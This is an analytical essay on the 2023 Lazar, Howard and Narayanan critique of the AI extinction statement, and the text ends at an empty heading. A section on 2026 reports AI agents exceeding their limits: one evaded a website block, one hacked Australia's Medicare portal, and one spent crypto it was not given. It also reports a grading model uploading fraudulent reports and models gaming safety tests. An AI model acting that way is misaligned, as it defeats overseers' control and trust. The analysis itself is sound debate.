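# Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's case against treating AI extinction as the urgent priority

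## What does the essay argue, and what was it answering?

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) is an essay of fewer than a thousand words by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They argue that other risks from artificial intelligence are just as important as extinction and much more urgent, and that the main danger comes from the people who control the technology. The essay was a same-day reply to the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures. The signatories wanted the world to treat the possible extinction of humanity through AI as one of its gravest problems.

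### The Statement and its signatories

The Statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The German broadcaster DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that it doesn't specify what the risks are, how severe the signatories think they are, how anyone might reduce them or whose job that would be.

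The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. The preamble explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. CAIS hoped a short statement would make this easier and show worried experts how many others shared their concern. But the preamble opens with "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", of which extinction is only the most extreme.

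The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm that AI already does. In it, the director of CAIS, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. A week later, the organisation's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* added bias, cyberattacks and weaponization. It also backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, including one to make developers legally liable for the harms their systems cause. CAIS plainly believed that the world could handle both the immediate risks and the risk of extinction.

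The heads of three leading AI companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. None of Meta's leaders signed. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed at the launch. Lazar and his co-authors describe the signatories as "a powerful group of AI technologists". That is fair for the top of the list but less so for the rest, which includes professors who study pandemics and climate change, a US congressman, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

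The subject had only just reached governments. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In the same month the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) listed among long-term risks the existential risk that might come with artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). Lazar and colleagues cite both as signs that extinction risk "went mainstream". The American example is weak, because existential risk takes up a single sentence of the chapter on safety and security, while the chapter before it spends about four pages on ethical, legal and social issues such as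 bias, privacy and the future of work.

Lazar is a philosopher who founded the MINT Lab at the Australian National University and moved it in 2025 to Johns Hopkins University, where he studies how democratic institutions can survive the arrival of powerful AI. Howard, a data scientist and entrepreneur, co-founded fast.ai, an institute that teaches AI to people from unlikely backgrounds. He also created ULMFiT, a system that, according to fast.ai's *About* page, is at the heart of today's major language models. Narayanan is a Princeton computer science professor who did early work on how machine learning reproduces racial and gender bias and wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published the essay on the fast.ai website and in the *AI Snake Oil* newsletter, which Narayanan and Kapoor have since renamed *AI as Normal Technology*.

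### The argument in steps

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two broad ways in which AI might kill everyone. The first is misuse, in which people might use AI to catastrophic effect, as when a small group designs a pathogen with a model's help. Misuse here includes negligence and recklessness as well as malice. The second is that an AI system might pursue its own goals, against human interests and outside human control. People in this debate call this rogue AI, and the essay calls it "runaway AI". Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies by either route. Philosophers often use a wider term, existential risk, which also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, but the argument over the Statement is mostly about extinction. Present harms are the damage that existing systems already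 do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and misinformation.

Importance is how much is at stake, and urgency is how much people lose by acting later instead of now. A problem can be urgent even when the harm is far off. For example, if a dam will burst in twenty years and the repair takes twenty years, the repair is urgent today.

Lazar and colleagues do not number their steps. In order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

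1. A global priority must be both important and urgent. This is a value judgement about which problems deserve the name.
2. People who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously will do harm sooner than rogue AI will, and are far more likely to. This is a prediction.
3. A focus on rogue AI may strengthen the firms that build AI. This is a prediction too, which the authors rest on a factual claim about the history of technology.
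4. Most signatories think that runaway AI is some way off and needs a significant scientific advance. This is a factual claim about what certain people believe. It becomes a prediction as soon as the argument relies on the belief being true.
5. Present harms are urgent, and people can reduce them now. This is mostly factual, though the authors add predictions about growing inequality and lost freedom.
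6. So present harms should come first, and the way to deal with them is to build institutions that also prepare for later risks. This is a value judgement, and the conclusion.

Premises 1 and 4 alone imply that extinction through rogue AI is not yet a global priority at all, though the authors write only that they "are not convinced" that it is. Step 6 is a different claim, and in one respect it is easier to accept. The Statement places extinction risk beside pandemics and nuclear war but does not rank it above present harms, so somebody could sign it in good conscience and still want present harms dealt with first.

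The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If runaway AI may be close, or if defences against it will take many years to build, then extinction risk is urgent as well as important and passes the test in premise 1. The conclusion is then reduced to the claim that present harms are urgent too. The authors' support for premise 4 is also ambiguous, because they report what they take the signatories to believe and then continue "If this is so". If "this" means that the signatories hold the belief, the argument shows at most that they are inconsistent, and it has no force against anyone who expects runaway AI soon. (The authors challenge signatories who do expect it to shut down their data centres.) If "this" means that the belief is true, the claim needs evidence, and the essay gives none.

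Even as a report of opinion, premise 4 was open to doubt at the time. The Center for AI Safety quoted OpenAI's view that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and Hinton's remark that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. These quotations suggest that some leading signatories thought the matter nearer than the essay implies. They don't refute the premise, because a system can outdo experts without escaping anybody's control, and some people would call ten years "a way off".

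Without premise 1, importance alone could make something a global priority, and even a fairly small chance of everyone's death would presumably qualify. Present harms would still call for action, but they would not automatically come first. No study can settle premise 1, since it concerns how people ought to use a label. Putting present harms ahead of extinction also requires that they be important enough for their greater urgency not to be outweighed by the higher stakes of extinction. The authors see this and write that other AI risks "are as important", but they do not argue for it. They call extinction bad and then turn to the other serious risks AI poses. A reader who thinks the death of everyone is worse than any amount of inequality will reject the claim that these risks are as important.

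Premise 2 objects that human misuse of AI is a likelier danger than an autonomous rogue agent. The authors concede that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous but take it to imply a rogue agent. Hendrycks, for one, meant both. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported that Hendrycks's list of pathways included the use of AI to create bioweapons. If the phrase covers both, premise 2 is no objection to the Statement, and it may even support treating extinction risk as urgent. The authors write that people will bring about "whatever harms" anyone fears from a rogue AI, and much earlier. Those harms include extinction, so the premise, taken literally, implies that people could cause extinction before the scientific advance on which premise 4 depends.

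They can reasonably answer that the way to remedy misuse is to govern people and firms, as they recommend. But this is an argument about how to reduce extinction risk, and it no longer supports the claim that the risk can wait. If premise 2 is false, however, the damage to their case is modest. Discrimination and surveillance continue regardless, and the only change to the conclusion is that it no longer extends into the near future.

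The rest of the argument could also stand without premise 3, which introduces the concentration of power, meaning control over AI by a few companies or governments. Others shared this worry. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), critics had objected that Altman's proposals for licensing bodies could hand a few companies an effective monopoly. If premise 3 is false, a focus on rogue AI does no harm in itself, and the case against it is only about the best use of limited effort. Hardly anybody disputes the part of premise 5 that AI systems do harm. Its other claim, that people can reduce the harm now, is about policy, and if it were wrong there would be little point in putting present harms first.

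Swoboda and colleagues examine a stronger version of this argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. In that version, AI could cause extinction only if humans fail in some way. Society has other good reasons to curb those failings, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over. They reply that AI might become dangerous through many separate decisions, none of them reckless in itself. A defender can insist that every such case involves some human failing, but then the premise is true of any technology and gives no guidance. The objection does not apply to Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who claim only that misuse is more likely and will come sooner. But this weaker claim still leaves a reason to do some work on rogue AI.

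### What the authors grant

The essay is much milder than its title. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan allow that the advances of 2023 may have raised the probability that a future AI system will "go rogue and wipe out humanity". They want the possibly extreme risks of future systems to be part of the conversation, as long as those risks do not dominate it. They also endorse the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a serious possible harm before the evidence for it is conclusive.

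The last of these commitments fits poorly with the rest. Extinction through AI is about as clear a candidate for precaution as one could find, because the harm would be total and the evidence is incomplete. But the authors commit to concrete steps only "where we can" take them, and they prefer to work on things that researchers can study, understand and control, meaning existing systems, their immediate successors and the societies around them. So their disagreement with CAIS is partly a practical one about how much anyone can usefully prepare for a machine that nobody can yet describe.

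The authors are also not entirely clear about what kind of priority they have in mind. They may mean that present harms have a stronger claim on people's effort than extinction does. But MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises the essay as arguing that the best way to avoid existential risk is to build research communities that work on better-understood risks from concrete systems. One line in the essay supports this reading, where the authors ask why anyone would trust society to manage future AI if it will not do the hard work on the AI it has. Work on present harms would then be a means of preventing extinction, and the argument would depend on whether the skills and institutions carry over from one problem to the other. That is an empirical question, which the authors raise only rhetorically.

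In one place they are more radical than the Statement. They ask whether a democratic majority exists anywhere for building "god-like AI" at all.

### Priority and distraction

The conclusion in step 6, the priority claim, is that present harms should come before extinction risk when people allocate effort. Critics of the Statement often also make the distraction claim, that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. Unlike the priority claim, which is about what people ought to do, the distraction claim is about cause and effect, and someone could check it by looking at what newspapers, funders and legislatures did.

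Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue for the first and only hint at the second. They do not want extreme risks to dominate the conversation, and they remark that people from underrepresented groups had long warned of societal-scale risks "without receiving so much attention". They come closest to a causal claim in premise 3, where they argue that rules written with rogue AI in mind entrench the power of the firms that build AI. That could happen even if newspapers covered present harms as fully as before.

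Swoboda and colleagues show what a full argument for distraction would require. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and it draws politicians' proposals towards future AI. A further premise connects these effects to neglect of present harms. These are all factual claims, and the essay touches on only a few of them, but its main conclusion does not need the others. If lawmakers turned out to have done more about present harms after May 2023 than before, that would count against the distraction claim but leave open which risk should come first.

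## Are the people who control AI a greater danger than AI itself?

Lazar and colleagues argue that people using AI will do harm sooner than any rogue system, and that the rules industry leaders want against rogue systems would make those leaders even more powerful. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The claims also support different policies, because the danger of misuse is a reason to restrict access to powerful AI, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen it.

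### Why misuse might come first

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan assert, without argument, that misuse will come before rogue AI, but an argument is easy to supply. To do great damage by itself, an AI system must be capable of the damage, have a goal that requires it, and get past whoever is supervising the system. A person who wants to use the system to do the same damage needs only the system's capability, since the person already has the goal and may well be the supervisor. So for any given harm, misuse should become possible no later than rogue AI does, and probably earlier.

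Whether the people who control AI are more likely than AI itself to cause a given harm depends on how many people want that harm. Many people want to defraud pensioners or smear a politician, but very few want to kill everyone, including themselves and their families. The claim that people are the greater danger is therefore less certain for worse harms, and least certain for extinction, which the Statement on AI Risk was about.

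People who misuse AI could still cause extinction without intending to. Swoboda and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. They suggest that similar methods could produce pathogens that spread more easily and resist treatment, while gene synthesis keeps getting cheaper. An engineered pandemic could conceivably kill everyone, though a chemical weapon can't. The Statement never uses the word "rogue" and covers this danger too.

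### The Argument from Human Frailty

The Argument from Human Frailty goes further than anything in the essay. Swoboda and colleagues, writing in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, assembled it from remarks by many critics and don't attribute it to any one of them. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers can still check the paper's objections to the argument for themselves.

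"Frailty" here covers ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, as well as the failings of whole organisations. It can affect how people design, use and regulate AI. The argument has four premises.

1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever they think about extinction.
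4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 3. The objection to premise 1 is that danger could result from many separate decisions, none of them reckless. Counting all of these decisions as human frailty would make the premise trivial. Swoboda and colleagues add that AI systems may contribute to AI research, in which case some of the decisions that lead to danger would not be human failings.

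Premise 2 is open to doubt because people can't always remove a necessary condition. House fires need oxygen, but fire brigades don't work by getting rid of it. Swoboda and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they ask whether humans can monitor a very advanced AI at all. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They also think that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent system. People usually reduce their failings by learning from their mistakes, and a single chance would leave little room for that.

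Premise 4 seems the weakest. We can't know which human failings matter most without studying the scenarios in which they lead to disaster, yet the argument's conclusion is that this work is unnecessary. No one has shown that studying these scenarios and addressing human failings would together take too many resources. Swoboda and colleagues concede that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. This is a good reason to do more about careless companies and malicious users, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI takeover.

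### Misuse and misbehaving agents in 2026

By late 2026 there were enough real cases to compare misuse with AI acting on its own, at least for harms well short of extinction. In October OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian covert propaganda campaign that had used ChatGPT. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They forged supposedly leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' social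 media comments attracted little attention.

These are clear cases of malicious misuse, but AI contributed little to them. Much of the research the sham centre published was honest work by its employees. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

OpenAI has also published a list of cases in which its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the list had reached 19 cases by mid-October. In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned".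 In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it should act, but it went ahead. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The breach of an Australian government portal is unusually well documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by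 emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day.

The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". What worried him was that the agent had climbed a fence without anybody asking it to, as he put it in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). (That report dates the breach to 18 July, the date the prime minister first gave.)

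Misuse came first, going by dates alone. By October 2026 OpenAI had been reporting on malicious uses of its models for two and a half years, while the earliest incident on its list of agent incidents is from January 2026. That fits what Lazar and his co-authors predicted, though the gap is small for a danger they expected "at a much earlier stage". The gap may also be partly due to late recording. OpenAI started the list only after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, and it discovered many of the incidents months late. The published cases are also a small sample. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in September, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

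These agents acted outside human control with no malicious human involved, though none of them was a rogue AI in the full sense. As far as anyone can tell, the agents that took the hospital data and breached the Medicare portal were trying to finish tasks people had set them and had no larger aim of their own.

A careless human is easier to find. OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet and took almost two months to record what it had done there. The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio suspects that, in the Hugging Face case, automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training, which made more cheating likely. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan include people who use AI "negligently" among their rogue humans, so they could count the Medicare breach as evidence for their view, but so could somebody worried about rogue AI. Counting incidents will not settle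 which danger comes first when a single event involves both a company's negligence and an AI system out of control.

The remedies also overlap. A more careful company would have cut the agent off from the internet, as OpenAI has since done during training and testing. But Forlini notes that nobody has a complete method for preventing this kind of behaviour. Developing one would take more than care. It would require technical research on how AI systems come to act against instructions, which is much of what people worried about rogue AI want to fund.

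### Would the rules protect the companies?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan write that industry leaders "have proposed interventions that would further cement their power". They link the phrase to a report on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards.

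A licensing scheme could entrench large companies because much of the expense of holding a licence, such as lawyers, audits and safety tests, is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance. A company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%, and would probably sell itself to a richer company or give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

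Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. Altman told the senators that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating. New York has since included such an exemption in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but only if their annual revenue is above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In the invented example, the $50 million company would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would pay about 4%.

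So the fixed-cost objection applies to badly drafted rules and is not a reason to leave rogue AI unregulated. But regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, can take other forms. Standards may require only what the largest companies already do. Penalties may also be too small to deter companies. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company it covers.

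Howard took the argument further about six weeks after the essay, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He objected to proposals that would make developers prove a model safe before releasing it. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. The only way to enforce such a guarantee is to keep the model itself away from the public, which leaves a few companies and governments with full access while everyone else gets a restricted product. If AI turns out to be as powerful as the signatories fear, that imbalance could itself destroy a free society. Howard preferred to regulate how people use AI and to keep its development open.

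This argument is better than the essay's because it doesn't depend on advanced AI being far off. The more powerful the technology, the worse a monopoly on it would be. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the essay's warning about rogue humans. If a malicious person with a capable model is the most likely cause of disaster, giving everyone the model increases the number of people who could cause one, and a law regulating its use will not deter someone who plans to start a pandemic. Howard answers that openness also equips the many people who would defend against such attacks. That may be true of software, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, but it is harder to believe of pathogens, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than an infection takes to spread.

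### Motives and effects

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan warn against technologists who profit from a dangerous product and want to "be trusted as the firefighters". Defenders of the Statement replied in June 2023 that many signatories had nothing to gain. Hinton had given up a prominent job at Google to speak freely, and he, Bengio and Stuart Russell were asking for limits on the field they had devoted their careers to. Some founders had also voiced the worry before they had companies to protect. Shane Legg discussed it in his doctoral thesis before he co-founded DeepMind, and Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

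The reply answers anyone who thinks the Statement was a marketing trick, but it doesn't answer the claim about power, which concerns what the rules would do. A professor with no shares in any AI company can sincerely support a licensing scheme that lets three of them dominate the market. The economist Bruce Yandle made the general point in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them. The bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were, though this didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink.

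### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

The same dispute arose again in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress to regulate his industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

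The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and outside testing are largely fixed costs, so they would favour big companies unless the law exempted small ones. The waiting period would most hold back the company with the strongest model, and companies further behind could use the time to catch up. Being able to block a training run would also give a government new power over Anthropic.

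It is also unclear whether Sacks's alternative would leave the companies with less power. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to go ahead, since Anthropic was the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, similarly said that weekend that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. This approach avoids regulatory capture only by letting the companies set their own rules. Noah (2026) rejected both positions in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He wanted regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

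A few weeks before Amodei's plan, safety advocates had made the opposite complaint about a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October, and the advocates called it weaker than the main one already there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, the government could have stopped a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Parekh reports that by December Amodei was proposing a federal minimum that states could exceed.

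The leaked bill supports Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's case better than Amodei's public plan does. It suggests that a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a law that leaves the government little practical power over the company. Public criticism got at least one clause changed, which suggests a remedy. The critics who called the bill too weak take catastrophic risk seriously, so concern about such risk doesn't automatically lead to rules that suit the industry.

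### Is there a majority for building it?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan ask whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". Polls can't settle what a democracy would decide after a real debate, but a few have measured opinion on similar questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible without regulation. In Britain, 60% of respondents to a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans.

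Both sponsors campaign against building such systems, and question wording probably affects the answers a good deal when the subject is so unfamiliar. The American figure also combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe, so it doesn't show a majority for a permanent ban. Still, neither poll shows any sign of majority support for building such systems on the terms on which companies are now trying to build them.

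Polls on the pace of AI are more common than these and easy to confuse with them. In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People who think AI is moving too fast may still want superhuman AI eventually, and those content with the present pace may never have considered whether anyone should build it.

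## Is the risk of extinction urgent?

Lazar and colleagues argue that the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk face a dilemma. If they believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should call for these systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. If they don't believe this, extinction is less urgent than the harms AI already does, and those harms should come first.

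This is a fair challenge to anyone who sounds alarmed but carries on as before, though a signatory could answer it in at least two ways. They might expect the danger in fifteen years but think the defences will take longer than that to build, or they might expect it soon but think that closing a single company would make matters worse.

### A signatory who missed the word "extinction"

At least one signatory, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier, doesn't think AI could cause human extinction (Schneier, 2023). He had signed because he thought AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, was a risk worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over, and the headlines surprised him. On 1 June 2023, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should have "focused on the word 'extinction'". He quoted the essay's passage about runaway AI being a way off, agreed with it, and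 resolved not to sign group statements in future.

Schneier's post shows that at least one signatory did not fear extinction, so the number of signatures is not a count of the experts who did. His case alone can't establish what most of the more than 350 signatories believed. Schneier also offered some reassurance, borrowed from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argued that people should see the trouble coming, because stupider and merely annoying machines will exist long before anyone builds a brilliant and malevolent one.

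### Would a shutdown only help a rival?

Defenders of the Statement replied within days that if a careful company closed, a less careful one would take the lead and the danger would grow. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to solve it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each stop or continue. The tables below rate each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), first for A and then for B. If both companies care mainly about winning the market, the outcomes look like this:

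| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

Now suppose both companies fear extinction. A company that wins the race alone has still built something that might kill everyone, including its own staff, so winning is now worse for it than both companies stopping.

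| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company has a reason to break an agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so each needs a way to check that the other is complying. If two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, they must want to win more than they fear extinction, which is roughly what Lazar, Howard and Narayanan suspected.

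In the second table, A still continues if B does, because A believes that B alone would be more dangerous than both companies together. That belief could easily be false, since a race may be more dangerous than one company working at its own pace. If it is false, A should stop regardless of what B does, and the essay's demand is right.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds a version of this belief. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, whose complaints included that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right about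 Anthropic's influence, but every leading company has a motive to believe this about itself.

Even if he is right, the reply only excuses a company from stopping alone. A company that fears extinction could still offer to stop if its rivals do, and to let inspectors check that it has stopped.

### When preparation takes longer than the time left

Even if runaway AI is a way off, as the essay supposes, work on defences may already be urgent. Suppose that AI could kill everyone in 15 years and that adequate defences would take 20 years to develop. Work that starts today will finish five years late, and each year of delay will add another year of danger without a defence.

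This seems the best of the replies, because it accepts the essay's factual premise and still rejects the conclusion. Its weak point is the assumption that people could use the 20 years to prepare. Early work helps only if it applies to the systems that people eventually build, and Lazar and colleagues think those systems depend on an advance that nobody can anticipate. Similarly, someone who set out in 1900 to make air travel safe might have spent decades working on airships instead of airplanes.

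Still, progress since 2023 has been slow enough to make a long estimate plausible. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and thinks even that is generous. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests. It is also hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months. Cotra is describing the difficulty of judging systems that companies have now or will have soon, which are the systems the essay wanted people to study. So the slow progress is not just proof of how little early work achieves, as a sceptic could say.

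### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

A risk of extinction can be urgent even if its probability is very low. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had a 1 in 80,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would be 100,000 a year. No government would ignore a product that killed that many people, even though most people would ignore a 1 in 80,000 chance in daily life. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

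Price himself compares the risk with that of commercial flying. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which he rounds to one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is a year of development, a chance of 1 in 80,000 would be 125 times his limit.

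Nobody knows the real probability. Price replies that this is often true of other risks too, and gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Doing nothing is also a decision, and decision-makers often have nothing better to use than experts' contested estimates.

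That is a good reason to take a risk seriously on poor evidence, but it doesn't help much with ranking risks. The two shuttle figures differ by a factor of a thousand. If the figure of 1 in 80,000 could be wrong by that much in either direction, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 100 to 100 million a year.

Another worry is that the principle might forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, anyone could block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that in any case the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very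 far from tiny".

Price is plainly right on this last point. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is at least 1% a year, or 800 times the invented figure. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote Geoffrey Hinton suggesting 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, and also saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. These are personal judgements, and probably rough ones, given how far apart Hinton's two numbers are. But Pascal's mugging is a problem about tiny probabilities, so to escape it Price only needs to show that the risk isn't tiny.

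Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", rather than to Lazar and colleagues. The editorial dismissed warnings of existential risk as fearmongering, while Lazar and colleagues are more careful and allow extreme risks a place in the conversation. Price's principle is about when to take a risk seriously, which is a much lower standard than putting it first, and he himself wants researchers to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

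Defenders of the Statement went further than Price, arguing that extinction matters more than other AI risks because people can recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction. This is mostly right, although a dictatorship with powerful enough AI might also be permanent. However, the argument is about how important extinction is, and doesn't show that it could happen soon.

### Where the next unit of effort does most

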